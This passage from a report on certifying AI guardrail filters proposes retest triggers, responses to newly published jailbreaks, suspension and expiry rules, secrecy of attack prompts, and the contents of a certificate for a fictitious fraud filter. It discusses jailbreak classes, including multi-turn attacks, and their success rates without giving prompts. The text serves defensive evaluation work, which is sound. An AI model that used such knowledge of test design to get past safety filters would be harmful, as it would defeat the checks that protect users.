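| New filter weights or new instructions to an LLM filter | Repeat the full test |
| New model behind the same filter | Repeat the validity check and the ASR tests |
| Stricter threshold | Recalculate from the logged scores, then confirm with fresh prompts |
| Looser threshold | Repeat the attack tests |
| New policy | Relabel the requests and repeat the tests for both kinds of error |
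| New language, file type or tool | Test it before adding it to the certificate |
| New servers, same software | Run the control prompts |

Providers of hosted services may update a model or filter every few weeks, so a full human test after every update would be impractical. The laboratory could run the fixed attack set and the legitimate requests automatically after each update, and repeat the expert search on a schedule. The certificate should give the dates of both the automated run and the expert search.

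### When a new attack should trigger a retest

The FIDO Alliance re-rates attacks as they become easier, but existing certificates remain valid when the requirements change. Vendors can still seek new certifications under the old version for six months, though in an emergency it closes immediately. The Alliance says this closing date does not mean that certified products have become untrustworthy. Keeping old certificates valid is reasonable for fingerprint readers, but jailbreaks spread too quickly for the same rule to suit guardrails.

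A guardrail laboratory should respond when someone publishes an attack that is easy to repeat and applies to the certified policy. It could first try the attack on 60 fresh harmful requests. If no attempt succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 5%, which is below a 7% pass mark. If any succeeds, the laboratory runs a full test of that attack species, and the scheme owner suspends the certificate if the product fails.

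FIDO does not announce suspensions publicly, although a suspended product disappears from its list. It gives vendors at least 30 days' notice before a suspension and revokes the certificate after 180 days of suspension. Both periods are too long for a guardrail. A few days would give an operator time to block the attack, and buyers should then see that the certificate is suspended. The public notice does not have to name the attack.

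After the operator fixes the problem, the laboratory should test variations of the attack and repeat the test on legitimate requests. A hurried fix might block only the published wording, or it might block many harmless prompts that resemble it.

Certificates should also expire, because some attacks never become public. Six months would be a reasonable first limit, but it is a guess, since nobody has measured how quickly guardrail results go out of date.

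### Which attacks to keep secret

NIST originally planned to keep all its attack types secret to discourage developers from tuning their software to them. It later named the types that several developers could already detect and published only error rates for the rest. This protects the harder tests, but a buyer can't tell which attacks the software handles badly.

A guardrail scheme could publish each attack's general class, the effort it required and its success rate, while keeping the exact prompts and harmful requests private. It should retire prompts after sending them to a hosted service, unless the provider has agreed not to keep them. Prompts used on frozen copies of the system on the laboratory's own machines can stay in use longer.

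Keeping the prompts secret makes it harder for outsiders to check the test. The laboratory could publish a checksum of the prompt file before testing, then let a second accredited laboratory inspect the file. A matching checksum would show that nobody had changed the prompts after seeing the results.

### What the certificate should state

A FIDO certificate gives the laboratory's evaluation date and the versions of the product, the requirements and the certification policy. A guardrail certificate needs more. Suppose Lintel, the fictitious fraud filter from the earlier example, passes its repeat test at a threshold of 0.50 with the same error rates as before. Its certificate might read:

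| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Lintel version 2.1 with one named model version, threshold 0.50 |
| Level tested | Filter plus model, without account monitoring |
| Scope | Fraud policy, typed prompts in the languages listed |
| Not tested | Images, uploaded documents, web search |
| Test date and expiry | 1–12 March 2027, expires 12 September 2027 |
| Worst species | Multi-turn conversation, medium effort: ASR 2.7% on the first try (interval 1.0% to 6.7%) |
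| Adaptive search | Best attack found, its success rate and the effort spent |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 2.5% of ordinary requests, 17% of requests from fraud-prevention staff |
| Prior access | Attack methods and prompts that the vendor saw before the test |
| Changes since the test | Date and result of each automatic retest |

The scheme should also control how vendors advertise the result. "Certified against jailbreaks" would be misleading. An accurate claim would be "In March 2027, the most successful of six attack types got harmful answers on 2.7% of first tries, and the filter blocked 2.5% of ordinary requests."
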